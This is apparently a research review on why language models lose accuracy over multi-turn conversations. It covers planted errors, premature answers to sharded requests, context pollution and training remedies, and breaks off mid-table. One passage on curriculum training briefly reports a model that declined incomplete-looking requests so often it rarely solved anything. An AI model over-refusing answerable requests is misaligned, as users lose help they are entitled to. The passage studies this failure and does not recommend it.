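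Nam and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, use up to 2,048 thinking tokens. Its accuracy on the shape questions also fell, so thinking doesn't protect every model from errors in its context. The small thinking budget may be part of the reason. The tasks also differed, since the wrong answer here was to the same question the model had to answer, while each turn of the running sum required a new total.

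Accuracy fell further as mistakes accumulated. The researchers gave three small open models multiple-choice questions from six tests. Averaged over the tests, accuracy fell by 10% to 42%, depending on the model, after one planted mistake, and by 24% to 62% after five.

Many of the new errors repeated the planted answer. On graduate-level science questions with four options, the researchers planted one of the three wrong options at random. If the planted answer had no influence, about a third of a model's wrong answers would match it. Across seven open models, 45% to 87% matched after two planted turns, and 75% to 99% matched after ten. This looks more like persistence than a general drop in accuracy, so it is weaker evidence of self-conditioning than the running-sum result.

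Models also copied replies that weren't mistakes. In 50 attempts at an open-ended question taken from real users' prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 49 different replies on average. When Nam and colleagues put one of those replies into its conversation history five times, the average fell to about eight. In *The Cost of Conversation*, 14 open models also repeated their previous answer in 29% to 65% of turns where a new clue contradicted it, while four frontier models did so in 15% to 29%.

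Training on planted mistakes can reduce the problem. Nam and colleagues added wrong answers to the conversations used for reinforcement learning and rewarded the model for answering correctly anyway. Compared with the same training without planted mistakes, average accuracy was 43% higher when the assistant's history contained errors and 60% higher when the user suggested a wrong answer. The gains did not reliably extend to the models' own mistakes. After three attempts at the science questions, Qwen3-4B scored 54.04% both before and after this training. This may be because resisting a planted answer only restores an ability the model already had, while recovering from its own mistake also requires finding an answer it missed.

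### Errors carried forward and errors newly made

If a model miscounts once and then continues correctly from the wrong number, every later count is wrong even though the model made only one mistake. Serval (2026) examined this in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* with a ledger of 400 records. For each record, Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, had to write how many records it had processed, copy the record's code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it also had to report a duplicate. The model's replies stayed in the context, and Serval scored each part of a reply separately.

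In 20 runs totaling 8,000 steps, the model never got the count wrong. Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, and the count failed in all 20 runs. The first miscount in each run could not have been caused by an earlier one. On one of the two machines used, 5,072 of the 8,000 lines had a wrong count. The error rate for codes and sums was 0.77% without the text and 0.58% with it, so the text mainly disrupted the number that the model had to carry from line to line.

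Serval also planted a single error, without adding any irrelevant text, by changing the count in the model's own reply at around step 100 to ten more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still exactly ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. Those later updates would be correct under the scoring rule for the running sum, because the model was still adding one each time, so the planted error persisted without causing new ones. The task instructions were to carry the count forward, so continuing from the previous line was a reasonable way to follow them.

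When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to that count within two steps in every run. Serval then tested whether reminders could also keep the irrelevant text from causing errors in the count, using 20 runs of 200 steps for each condition.

| Added before each record | Runs with a wrong count | Share of lines with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | 15 of 20 | 37% |
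| Irrelevant text and the true count | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Irrelevant text and a neutral sentence of the same length | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| Irrelevant text, with the true count given once, after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |

A single reminder was unreliable. In 5 of the 15 runs that needed one, the model never returned to the true count, and in 4 others it recovered for at least five steps and then went wrong again. The repeated reminder worked, but it came from the experimenter's software, which always had the true count. An ordinary application would need its own reliable source for that count.

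An error rate that rises over time is weak evidence of self-conditioning, as the duplicates show. The model mishandled them several times more often after step 200. Serval reran the analysis using only steps with no earlier error of any kind, and the rate still rose. On one machine, it went from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Past mistakes can't explain that rise, though it is based on very few errors. The later steps were harder because the model had more codes to remember and some duplicates came after a gap of 150 or 300 records.

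### When a mistake has effects outside the conversation

One remedy is to replace the wrong answers in the context with correct ones. That worked in the running-sum task, where the history was only text. But if an AI agent has booked the wrong restaurant or changed a database, editing the transcript doesn't undo that. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested the remedy for agents in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped other models' attempts at planning tasks, such as filling in a weekly schedule, after a wrong entry had gone into the plan. They then edited the record of what had happened and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there.

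When the researchers changed the record to show that the agent had entered the correct value, but left the wrong one in the plan, the share of upcoming entries that ended up correct fell from 50% to 44%. When they left the error in the record and added a note that identified it and gave the correct value, the share was 66%, compared with 51% for a note with no useful content. The correct value was in the context in both cases, so its presence alone was not enough to improve later entries. The note also had the advantages of appearing as a user's message and marking the entry as still in need of fixing.

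In a second test, Pakhomov and colleagues varied whether a change the agent had just made to a database was really there, and whether the record reported success or failure. When the change was missing, the agent completed 28% of tasks after a report of success and 45% after a report of failure. When the change was present, it completed 49% after a report of success and 38% after a report of failure.

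## Answering before the request is complete

In most of the experiments described so far, the model had all the information it needed and still made mistakes. A model can also give a wrong answer because the user hasn't yet mentioned a necessary detail. Giving a full answer at that point, instead of asking or waiting for the detail, is called premature commitment. The model then has to revise its answer when the user provides the detail.

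In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same tasks either in one message or spread over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average over several turns.

### Splitting a request into pieces

The researchers took instructions from existing tests and split each one into pieces, which they call shards. A conversation that reveals the pieces one turn at a time is a sharded conversation. In an earlier version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a math problem about Jay, who is getting ready for a snowball fight. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it takes to have 60. The sharded version has five pieces:

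1. How long will it be until Jay is ready for the fight?
2. The fight is with Jay's sister.
3. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. The goal is 60 snowballs.
5. Two snowballs melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth piece, a model might answer three hours, since 60 / 20 = 3. With the fifth piece, Jay loses eight snowballs an hour, so his net gain is only 12 an hour and the right answer is 60 / 12 = 5 hours. A model that has already answered three hours has to recognize that its calculation no longer applies.

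The researchers used GPT-4o to propose how to split each instruction into pieces. The first piece always states the general goal, and the others have to make sense in any order. To check that the pieces kept all the information, the researchers ran each instruction ten times in its original wording, ten times as a list of pieces and ten times as a shuffled list. They discarded an instruction if either list scored below 80% of the original wording's score. Two of the researchers then reviewed the rest by hand, which left 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks.

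GPT-4o-mini played the user. It could see all the pieces and the conversation so far. At each turn it chose the piece that fitted best and reworded it slightly. If the model under test asked how many snowballs Jay wanted, the simulated user could reply with the piece that gave the number. The researchers didn't tell the model under test that the request was incomplete or that more messages would follow. Whenever the model attempted an answer, the software scored it, and the conversation ended at the first correct answer or when no pieces remained.

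Each conversation's score was that of its best attempt. This should have favored sharded conversations, because the model had several attempts in them and only one when it received everything at once. The researchers also read several hundred conversations and found that simulation errors had disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2% of them.

They used five types of conversation:

- **Full:** the original instruction in one message.
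- **Concat:** all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list.
- **Sharded:** at most one new piece per turn.
- **Recap:** a sharded conversation with an extra message at the end, which tells the model that its earlier answers were wrong and lists all the pieces again.
- **Snowball:** a sharded conversation in which each message also repeats all the earlier pieces. (The name has nothing to do with the snowballing of false claims.)

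The main experiment used the first three types. It ran each instruction ten times for each model and type, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

### Average, best case and spread

Ten runs of the same instruction show how consistent a model is as well as how good it is. If $S_1, \dots, S_N$ are the scores from $N$ runs, each between 0 and 100, the three measures are

$$P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i, \qquad A=\text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U=\text{percentile}_{90}(S)-\text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

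$P$ is the average performance. $A$, the aptitude, is roughly the score in the model's best runs, and $U$, the unreliability, is the gap between its best and worst runs. The researchers calculate all three for each instruction and then average each over all instructions.

Suppose a model solves Jay's problem in seven runs out of ten. Seven scores are 100 and three are 0, so $P = 70$. The 90th percentile is 100 and the 10th percentile is 0, which gives $A = 100$ and $U = 100$.

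Average aptitude fell from about 76 in full conversations to 65 in sharded ones, a drop of 15%. Average unreliability rose from about 24 to 50, an increase of 112%. Stronger models were more reliable when given the full instruction, but all 15 models were about equally unreliable in sharded conversations. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly kept their ability but became much less consistent.

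On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, these measures exaggerate that contrast. A model that solves a problem in eight runs out of ten and a model that solves it in two both get $A = 100$ and $U = 100$, so a fall from eight to two, though serious, changes neither number. The small loss of aptitude does show that models still reached the right answer at least occasionally for most of the instructions they could solve at all.

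### The size of the drop

The table below gives the average score on each task across the 15 models. The average for summaries covers only 13, because the documents were too long for two models. The first four tasks have right-or-wrong answers, and the last two have graded scores.

| Task | Full | Concat | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a Python function | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Writing a database query | 88 | 81 | 36 |
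| Calling software functions, for instance to play songs | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| School math | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Writing a caption for a table | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summarizing documents with citations | 22 | 21 | 14 |

The 39% is an average of relative drops. For each model and task, the researchers divided the sharded score by the full score, then averaged the results. GPT-4.1, for example, kept between 49% and 77% of its full score, depending on the task, and 61.8% on average, which is a drop of 38.2%. All 15 models together kept an average of 61%. This method gives a fall from 22 to 14 on summaries the same weight as a fall from 90 to 57 on function calls.

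Laban and colleagues also write that performance fell from 90% to 65%. That is a drop of 25 points, or 28% in relative terms, which doesn't match the 39% drop. These figures also differ from the averages across models on the four right-or-wrong tasks, which are about 84% and 49%.

Concat scores averaged 95.1% of full scores, so the pieces contained enough information, and the new wording explains little of the drop. The researchers had already discarded the instructions that did badly as a list, which made a high figure likely but also made the remaining instructions a fair test of what happens when the same pieces arrive over several turns.

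Two turns were enough to cause a large drop in performance. In a smaller experiment, Laban and colleagues split each of 31 complex instructions into two to eight pieces. For GPT-4o, unreliability rose from 19 with the whole instruction to 49 with two pieces, while aptitude fell from 100 to 87. They conclude that the number of pieces matters little once there is more than one. GPT-4o's results only partly support this, because its unreliability kept rising, to 71 with eight pieces.

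### Temperature, reminders and reasoning

Some of the inconsistency comes from the random choice of tokens, which a lower temperature reduces. When GPT-4o received the full instruction at once, its unreliability fell from 17.8 at temperature 1 to 2.8 at temperature 0. In sharded conversations, it was still 29.7 when both GPT-4o and the simulated user ran at temperature 0. Even at that setting, one different word in an early turn can lead to a different conversation.

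Repeating the user's requirements helped more. On the four right-or-wrong tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 in sharded conversations, 65.3 in Snowball conversations and 76.6 with a recap at the end. It scored 90.9 with the Concat message, which contained the same list as the recap, so the earlier turns probably lowered the score even when the last message contained everything. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern. A recap is hard to use in practice because developers can't know which message will be the user's last.

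The researchers also added a sentence to GPT-4o's system prompt warning that the user might not provide everything at once and that the model could ask for clarification. Its average score rose by only about one point, from 59.1 to 60.2. Its score rose seven points on Python functions but fell six points on function calls.

The two models that Laban and colleagues classify as reasoning models did no better than the others. OpenAI's o3 kept 64.1% of its full performance and DeepSeek R1 kept 60.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also generates reasoning before it answers, kept 64.5%. Replies from o3 and R1 were on average 33% longer than those from the other models, and the researchers suspect that longer replies introduce more assumptions. In five of the six tasks, conversations with shorter replies scored higher. When the task was writing Python functions, the average score was 55.3 in the fifth of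 conversations with the shortest replies and 42.5 in the fifth with the longest.

### How early answers may do harm

Laban and colleagues grouped the conversations about Python functions and math by how early the model first attempted an answer. When the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, the average score was 30.9. The average rose with each later fifth and reached 64.4 in the last. This comparison wasn't possible for the other tasks, because models usually attempted an answer in the first turn. In two of those tasks, captions and summaries, the test required an attempt at every turn, so the early answers are not evidence of premature commitment.

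The comparison doesn't prove that early answers caused the failures. Some instructions may both invite early guesses and be harder to solve. The stopping rule could also have affected the result. A conversation ends at its first correct answer, so if the researchers measured progress against the conversation's actual length, a correct first attempt would always fall in the last fifth.

The length of the answers is more direct evidence that models build on their early attempts. In several tasks, the first attempt in a sharded conversation was about as long as an answer to the full instruction, but each later attempt was longer, and the final attempts were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the full instruction. Even correct Python functions averaged 850 characters in sharded conversations, compared with 668 with the full instruction, and correct database queries averaged 129 characters, compared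 with 113. Laban and colleagues attribute the extra length to earlier assumptions that the model never removed. In Jay's case, this would be like keeping the three-hour calculation and adding a correction for melting, instead of starting again with 12 snowballs an hour.

Models also gave less weight to information from the middle of a conversation. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents at each turn and asked the model to consider all of them. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to documents from that turn and 13% to documents from the first, but only 8% each to documents from the second and third. A model that gives less weight to the middle turns may miss a requirement even if it has made no false assumption, so early answers are probably not the only cause of the drop.

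Models also tend to answer early when the simulated users are less cooperative. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) tested ten models with six types of simulated user, including some who gave vague or contradictory replies. The models generally asked too few questions and answered too soon, and they did worse as the conversations grew longer.

### Whether an early guess is reasonable

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object to treating an early guess as simply a mistake. They argue that when a request is unclear, it is rational for a model to answer what a typical user would probably mean, instead of refusing or asking one question after another, because developers train chatbots to be helpful and evasive replies often receive low ratings.

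They divide the task into working out what the user wants and doing it:

$$P(R \mid C)=\sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C)$$

Here $C$ is the conversation so far, $I$ is something the user might want, and $R$ is a reply. $P(R \mid I)$ describes how the model carries out a task once the intention is clear, and $P(I \mid C)$ describes how it infers the intention from the conversation. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the second factor. They argue that because the context lacks the details users leave out, a larger model would only get better at guessing what the average user wants.

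Missing information can explain wrong answers in the early turns, but not why the final answer is still wrong so often. After the fourth piece of Jay's problem, nothing in the context mentions melting, so no model could infer it. By the last turn, however, the user has supplied every piece, and models do almost as well with those pieces in one message as with the original instruction. The test also doesn't penalize early guesses directly, since only the best attempt counts.

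A narrower version of the objection is more convincing. The simulated user rarely says that an answer is wrong and usually just adds the next detail. Liu and colleagues suggest that models treat this as approval of the previous answer. If a user is told "three hours" and replies only that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, they could mean that the calculation needs redoing or just be adding a comment. The recap may have helped partly because it told the model that its earlier answers were wrong, although it also repeated all the requirements.

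Liu and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a second model, the mediator, rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the assistant. To prepare the mediator, they took five instructions from each task and, for each, paired a failed conversation with the single message that had worked. Another model then turned the differences into general rewriting rules. The scores below are averages over the four right-or-wrong tasks.

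| Model | Full | Sharded | Sharded with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The full score for GPT-5.2 seems slightly too high, because its scores on the four tasks average about 91.) The mediator recovered between half and two-thirds of the loss, which is useful in practice. This recovery is also evidence against the claim that the details were missing from the context. The mediator had only the conversation and some general rules, so any task detail it correctly restored must have been in the conversation.

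One of the rules required the mediator to take details only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. So the improvement may come from a better reading of the user's intention, or simply from keeping the model's earlier answers out of its context. Experiments that edit the history can test the second explanation separately.

Liu and colleagues also tried Mem0, a tool that stores facts from a conversation and retrieves them later. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5. They conclude that the model usually had the facts but failed to work out how to apply them. This fits the Concat result but is hard to reconcile with their argument that the facts were absent.

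Their paper also misstates the results of Laban and colleagues, who found that performance drops by 39% on average. The paper gives the drop as about 60% whatever the size of the model, but the figures near 60% in those results, which range from 50.5% to 66.1%, are the shares of performance that models kept.

### Newer models

Laban's team later repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onwards. The drop shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026). Results improved most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10% to 20%. The real improvement may be smaller, because The Decoder describes the new drop as measured against Concat, while the original 39% was measured against the full instruction. Against Concat, the original drop was roughly 36%.

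Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models on the same six tasks in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, published in September 2026. They report the gap between full and sharded scores on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the tasks:

| Model | Gap |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.137 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.164 |
| GPT-4o | 0.193 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.211 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.224 |

These are absolute differences, so 0.137 means 13.7 points out of 100 and can't be compared directly with a relative drop of 33%. The methods differed too. Li and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, limited each reply to 1,000 tokens and scored only the final answer.

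GPT-4o's gap was 19 points in the newer study and about 28 points in Laban and colleagues' results, which gives some idea of how much the method matters. Within the newer study, GPT-5.6 Luna's gap was about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with the full instruction but not the smallest gap, so being better at a task doesn't guarantee an equal improvement in handling it over several turns.

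The size of the gap also varied by task. It was large for all five models on database queries and function calls, while summaries were the most stable. Results for Python functions and math depended more on the model. A single percentage is therefore a poor guide to how a particular model will do on a particular kind of request.

The size of the drop for real users is also uncertain. Laban suspects that it is larger, because people change their minds and the simulated user never does. But real users can object to a wrong answer as soon as they notice it, and some give all the details at the start. Laban and colleagues cite a study in which people recreated complete instructions through a chat interface and included everything about a third of the time. If a conversation has gone wrong, they recommend asking the model to gather all the requirements into one instruction and using that instruction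 to start a new conversation.

### Training models to wait or ask

The paper by Laban and colleagues won an award at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and the award committee pointed to a gap between most training data and the way people use the models (ICLR, 2026). Several groups have tried to close this gap with further training.

In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on two kinds of conversation. In one, the user eventually revealed every piece of the problem, and the model earned a reward for a correct final answer. In the other, the conversation stopped while information was still missing, and the model earned a reward for saying so. Training began with complete problems and moved on to longer conversations as the model improved.

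After this training, the open model Qwen3-8B kept 75.1% of its Concat performance in sharded conversations, up from 62.6%. It recognized incomplete requests 73.4% of the time, up from 33.5%. The researchers ran the model with its thinking mode off, so the results may not apply to reasoning models.

Too much reward for waiting made the model useless. The researchers varied the share of incomplete conversations in the training of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B:

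| Share of incomplete conversations | Concat performance kept | Incomplete requests recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

With no reward for waiting, the model recognized fewer incomplete requests than before, which supports the argument that rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing. It still got somewhat better at sharded conversations, so practice with several turns helps even if the model keeps answering early. At 50%, it declined so often that it rarely solved anything.

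Learning to wait doesn't always help a model keep more of its performance. Li, Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro. It then recognized 49.0% of incomplete requests, up from 33.5%, but the share of performance it kept rose only from 62.6% to 62.7%.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) found something similar in *Found in Conversation*. They first trained open models on example conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for a specific missing detail until it has all the information. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on sharded math problems from 44.7% to 55.6%. Before the training, the model had scored 71.5% when it received all the pieces in one message, so the training closed only about two-fifths of the gap. Part of the remaining gap may be because the trained model also tended to wait when it had enough information.

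The second stage used the model as its own teacher. The original model read all the pieces in one message and wrote an answer. The researchers then trained a copy, which had read the pieces over several turns, to make the same predictions for every token of that answer. They minimized

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t\in Y} D_{JS}\!\left(p_t^{\text{one message}}\,\|\,p_t^{\text{conversation}}\right)$$

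where $Y$ is the set of token positions in the answer and the two $p_t$ are the probabilities that the two copies give to each possible token at position $t$. $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

With both stages, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71.7%, which closed the gap. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the method recovered 75% to 100% of the loss on math. Four ways of making the models wait without further training, such as extra instructions or a check before each answer, gave small gains or made results worse. The training lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 7.6 points when all the pieces were in one message.

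These results support the view that the models already had the ability they needed. The teacher had the same information as the copy in training, so the difficulty of the problems can't have caused the drop. The results are weaker evidence about what early answers contribute to the drop, because the copy learned both to wait and to give better final answers after a conversation, and the second change made the larger difference.

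Other methods change what the model takes from earlier turns. *MAIGO* (2026) also uses a model as its own teacher, but the teacher reads the conversation without the assistant's earlier replies. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to maintain a short running summary instead of rereading the whole conversation. Accuracy had dropped by up to 65% in their tests, and this training recovered a significant part of the loss. The trained models also did better when given the full history, so the shorter context can't fully explain the improvement.

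A model that waits for missing details also has to recognize when the request is complete. In most sharded tests the last message supplies a needed detail, so a model loses nothing by waiting for the end. But if the last message in Jay's problem only added that the fight is with Jay's sister, the model should already have answered. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) introduces a test that labels each turn by whether the user has supplied enough information so far. Labeling the turns was difficult. Eight people checked a draft and found that it treated some details as necessary when they only confirmed what a model would assume anyway. In that draft, 21% of the conversations were complete before the last turn.

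## What happens when the model's earlier answers are removed

Models do worse when a request arrives over several turns, and their own early answers are a plausible cause. A direct test is to keep the user's messages, remove the model's earlier replies, and see whether its later replies improve. Several groups ran versions of this test in 2026 and found that removing the replies often helps but on average recovers only part of the lost performance. On some tasks, it makes results worse.

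### Real conversations without the old replies

Huang and colleagues took 350 conversations of five to ten exchanges from two public collections of real chats. Four models, including GPT-5.2, replied to each user message after the first, given different versions of the history. GPT-5 compared each reply from a reduced history with the same model's reply from the full history, and chose the better one or declared a tie. The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with a reduced history, by which the researchers meant that the difference was small or not significant.

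| History the model received | Similar quality | Similarly on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the latest exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User messages and a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| No history | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

So little history was enough partly because 36.4% of the later user messages were new requests that made sense by themselves. These results therefore show that old replies are often unnecessary, but not that they do damage.

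When the models read their own earlier replies instead of those in the recorded chats, the placeholder version did better, and it slightly beat the full history for two of the four models. But for one of those two, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the full history did slightly better when GPT-5 judged only the final answers and not the thinking. All these comparisons also depend on GPT-5's judgment. One of the researchers checked that judgment on 80 comparisons and agreed with GPT-5 about quality in 74.

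Each school math problem has a known answer, so no judge is needed. Huang and colleagues ran 103 of the sharded math problems with and without the model's earlier replies, and removing the replies recovered part of the lost accuracy. In some of the conversations that improved, the model had invented a detail and kept using it, or had carried a faulty argument forward until it concluded that the problem was impossible.

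The placeholder version also included an instruction to answer only the user's most recent message. In a sharded conversation, that message contains just one piece of the problem, so the instruction probably hindered the model, and the recovery might have been larger without it.

### Context pollution

Huang and colleagues use the term context pollution for errors, assumptions or habits of style that carry over from earlier model turns into later ones where they don't belong. To estimate how common it is, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 real conversations. Claude flagged 104 replies, or 14.3%, and at least one reply in 39.3% of the conversations. It sorted them into five types:

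- **Intent override** (39 replies). The model follows an assumption or task from an earlier reply instead of the new instruction. Qwen3-4B, for example, explained how to call one Python function inside another. When the user asked it to reflect on its response, it wrote a second tutorial.
- **Code carryover** (30). The model reuses faulty code, or keeps the syntax of a programming language after the user has asked for a different one.
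- **Factual hallucination carryover** (27). The model repeats a false fact. In another Qwen3 conversation, the model listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* among novels with child narrators, although both have adult narrators. The user then supplied an essay that mentioned neither book and asked for an abstract, and the model put both into it.
- **Reasoning trace carryover** (6). Long-winded reasoning or a stylistic habit returns, sometimes in a stronger form.
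- **Formula carryover** (1). The model applies an earlier formula where it doesn't fit.

(These counts add up to 103, one fewer than the total.)

The 14.3% figure is based on one model's judgments of another model's replies, and the researchers checked only some of the flagged cases by hand. It can also be hard to tell where an error came from. In one conversation, GPT-5.2 attributed a paper about a US car-scrappage program to the wrong economists. The researchers suspect that it took the names from a related paper that it had probably used in an earlier reply. But GPT-5.2 could have confused two papers on similar subjects even without the earlier reply.

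### Whether the flagged errors would have disappeared anyway

Long contexts can make models less accurate whatever they contain, so Huang and colleagues tested whether length alone was responsible. For the 96 flagged replies in the three largest categories, they replaced all the earlier assistant turns with unrelated text of the same length, using random Python code for the coding cases and random Wikipedia passages for the rest. GPT-5.2 then answered again, and Claude flagged none of the new replies. The researchers conclude that the content of the earlier replies had caused the pollution.

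This result needs some caution because the researchers retested only replies that Claude had already flagged. Cases selected for an extreme result tend to be less extreme when measured again, because the first result was partly luck. This is called regression to the mean. Some of the 96 replies may have been unlucky samples, and Claude may have flagged others by mistake. Such cases would often have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the same history, but the researchers report no such rerun.

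It is possible to put a limit on how much luck could explain. In the most extreme case, the flags would be pure chance, and a rerun would be flagged at the ordinary rate of 14.3%. About 14 of the 96 replies would then be flagged a second time, and the probability of none would be

$$(1-0.143)^{96} \approx 4\times10^{-7}$$

Regression to the mean could therefore account for most of the fall, but not for a fall all the way to zero.

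The definition of pollution could explain the rest. A reply counts as polluted only if its fault came from an earlier assistant turn, and random Wikipedia passages contain almost nothing that GPT-5.2 could plausibly carry over. In one reply, it apologized for the irrelevant text in its earlier messages. The new replies could have contained just as many errors without Claude flagging them. A better test would have counted all errors, both with the original history and with the filler.

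### Neutral replies in sharded conversations

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li and colleagues avoided this selection problem by testing nearly all their conversations, including the successful ones. They started from completed sharded conversations on six tasks with five models. They kept the user's messages, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model regenerate the last reply.

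Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 0.027 gain has a 95% confidence interval of 0.013 to 0.041, so it is probably real but small. The same models had lost about 0.19 on average between full and sharded conversations, so neutral replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

Removing the model's earlier answers raised scores by 0.223 on function calls and lowered them by 0.133 on Python functions, while the changes on the other four tasks were small or uncertain. Average scores rose for four of the five models but fell by 0.149 for DeepSeek V3.2.

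When the model's earlier answers were removed, 303 of the 595 failed conversations on tasks with right-or-wrong answers became successes (50.9%), and 195 of the 1,329 successful ones became failures (14.7%). Chance inflates both percentages, since some conversations would have changed category if the model had generated its last reply again with the earlier answers still in place. These random changes should roughly cancel out in the total, which rose from 1,329 to 1,437 successes out of 1,924 conversations (69.1% to 74.7%).

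Replacing long replies with one word also makes the context much shorter, which could help by itself. To test this, Li and colleagues ran a second version of 264 conversations, repeating "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short version. The token counts didn't match exactly, but the result makes length an unlikely explanation.

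They also checked whether the improvement came just from giving the model another try. In 40 conversations where Qwen3-14B had done worse than with the full instruction, they had it rewrite its last reply with the history unchanged. The model scored 0.358 higher when neutral replies replaced its earlier answers than it did in this rerun. The gain would be much smaller in an ordinary sample, because the researchers chose conversations that had gone wrong. But the comparison is fair, because both versions gave the model a new attempt at the same conversations.

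### Replacing one reply at a time

Removing all of the model's earlier replies discards useful text needlessly if only a few of them cause trouble. Li and colleagues looked for the harmful ones by replacing one earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and having the model generate its later replies again, in response to the same user messages. They repeated this for every earlier reply in 237 conversations where the model had scored lower than with the full instruction.

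In 151 of these conversations (63.7%), at least one replacement raised the final score. In the average conversation, 31.5% of replacements raised the score, 57.6% left it unchanged and 10.8% lowered it.

The 63.7% is less impressive than it looks, because each conversation had about six replies to replace and so about six chances to improve. Suppose that rewriting a failed conversation produces a success 15% of the time with no edit at all. The chance of at least one success in six tries is then

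$$1-(1-0.15)^6 \approx 0.62$$

which is nearly the share they found. The 15% is only an illustration, but it shows why the experiment needed a comparison with unedited reruns. The 10.8% is also misleading, in the other direction. In 157 of the 237 conversations, the answer was simply right or wrong and the model had started with a score of zero, so no replacement could have lowered it.

Li and colleagues compared replacing a reply with keeping it, for 219 replacements in the 40 Qwen3-14B conversations. In the control, they kept the original reply and had the model rewrite only what followed it. Replacing the reply scored 0.085 higher on average than the control, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.027 to 0.154. This is good evidence that single replies can harm later ones, at least in this model. Replacement did better than the control in 57 cases, the same in 127 and worse in 35, so a replacement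 chosen at random is not a reliable repair.

Another experiment suggests that the harm is concentrated in a small part of the text. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (November 2026) tested 111 passages from the assistant's turns in 30 sharded conversations by rerunning the last turn many times with and without each passage. On average, removing a passage raised accuracy by only two percentage points. But in 16 cases, removing the passage raised or lowered accuracy by at least 25 points, compared with about nine cases expected by chance.

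No simple method yet identifies harmful replies in advance. Li and colleagues found that a reply's position in the conversation poorly predicted whether it was harmful. In Qwen3-14B, they also examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes when the model processes a new one. Harmful replies received about as much attention as replies that made no difference. Helpful replacements shifted attention among the earlier replies in a consistent way only for function calls, and other internal measurements also varied by task.

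### When the earlier replies are needed

Removing the replies did the clearest harm on Python functions, where four of the five models scored lower. When the next message only adds a detail, a model can revise the function it has already drafted, but without that draft it has to start again. A history of "Acknowledged" replies may also do some harm itself, since it gives the model several examples of not writing code.

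Removing earlier answers doesn't always do harm. *Agentic Context Management* also includes a test in which GPT-5.4-mini wrote Python functions in 100 sharded conversations. Its success rate rose from 83% to 92% when the software replaced the history with a fresh statement of the request. The model also had instructions to write exactly one function and take its inputs as arguments. Without such instructions, an earlier draft might be the model's only reminder of the required format, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

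Removing all the assistant's turns can make agents that use tools fail completely. In a test where an agent diagnoses telephone faults for customers, three models completed 68% to 79% of the tasks with the full history and none without the assistant's turns. Those turns contained the results of the agent's checks, so without them it repeated the same checks until it reached the step limit.

The strongest evidence that earlier replies don't cause most of the decline comes from medical questions. For *THREADMED-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected conversations from a Reddit forum where verified health professionals answer patients. They gave five models the patients' questions in order, and GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 100 against the physician's answer. All five did worse on the follow-up questions. The researchers then repeated the test with the physicians' answers in place of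 the models' own earlier replies.

| Model | First question | Third question, after the model's own replies | Third question, after physicians' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
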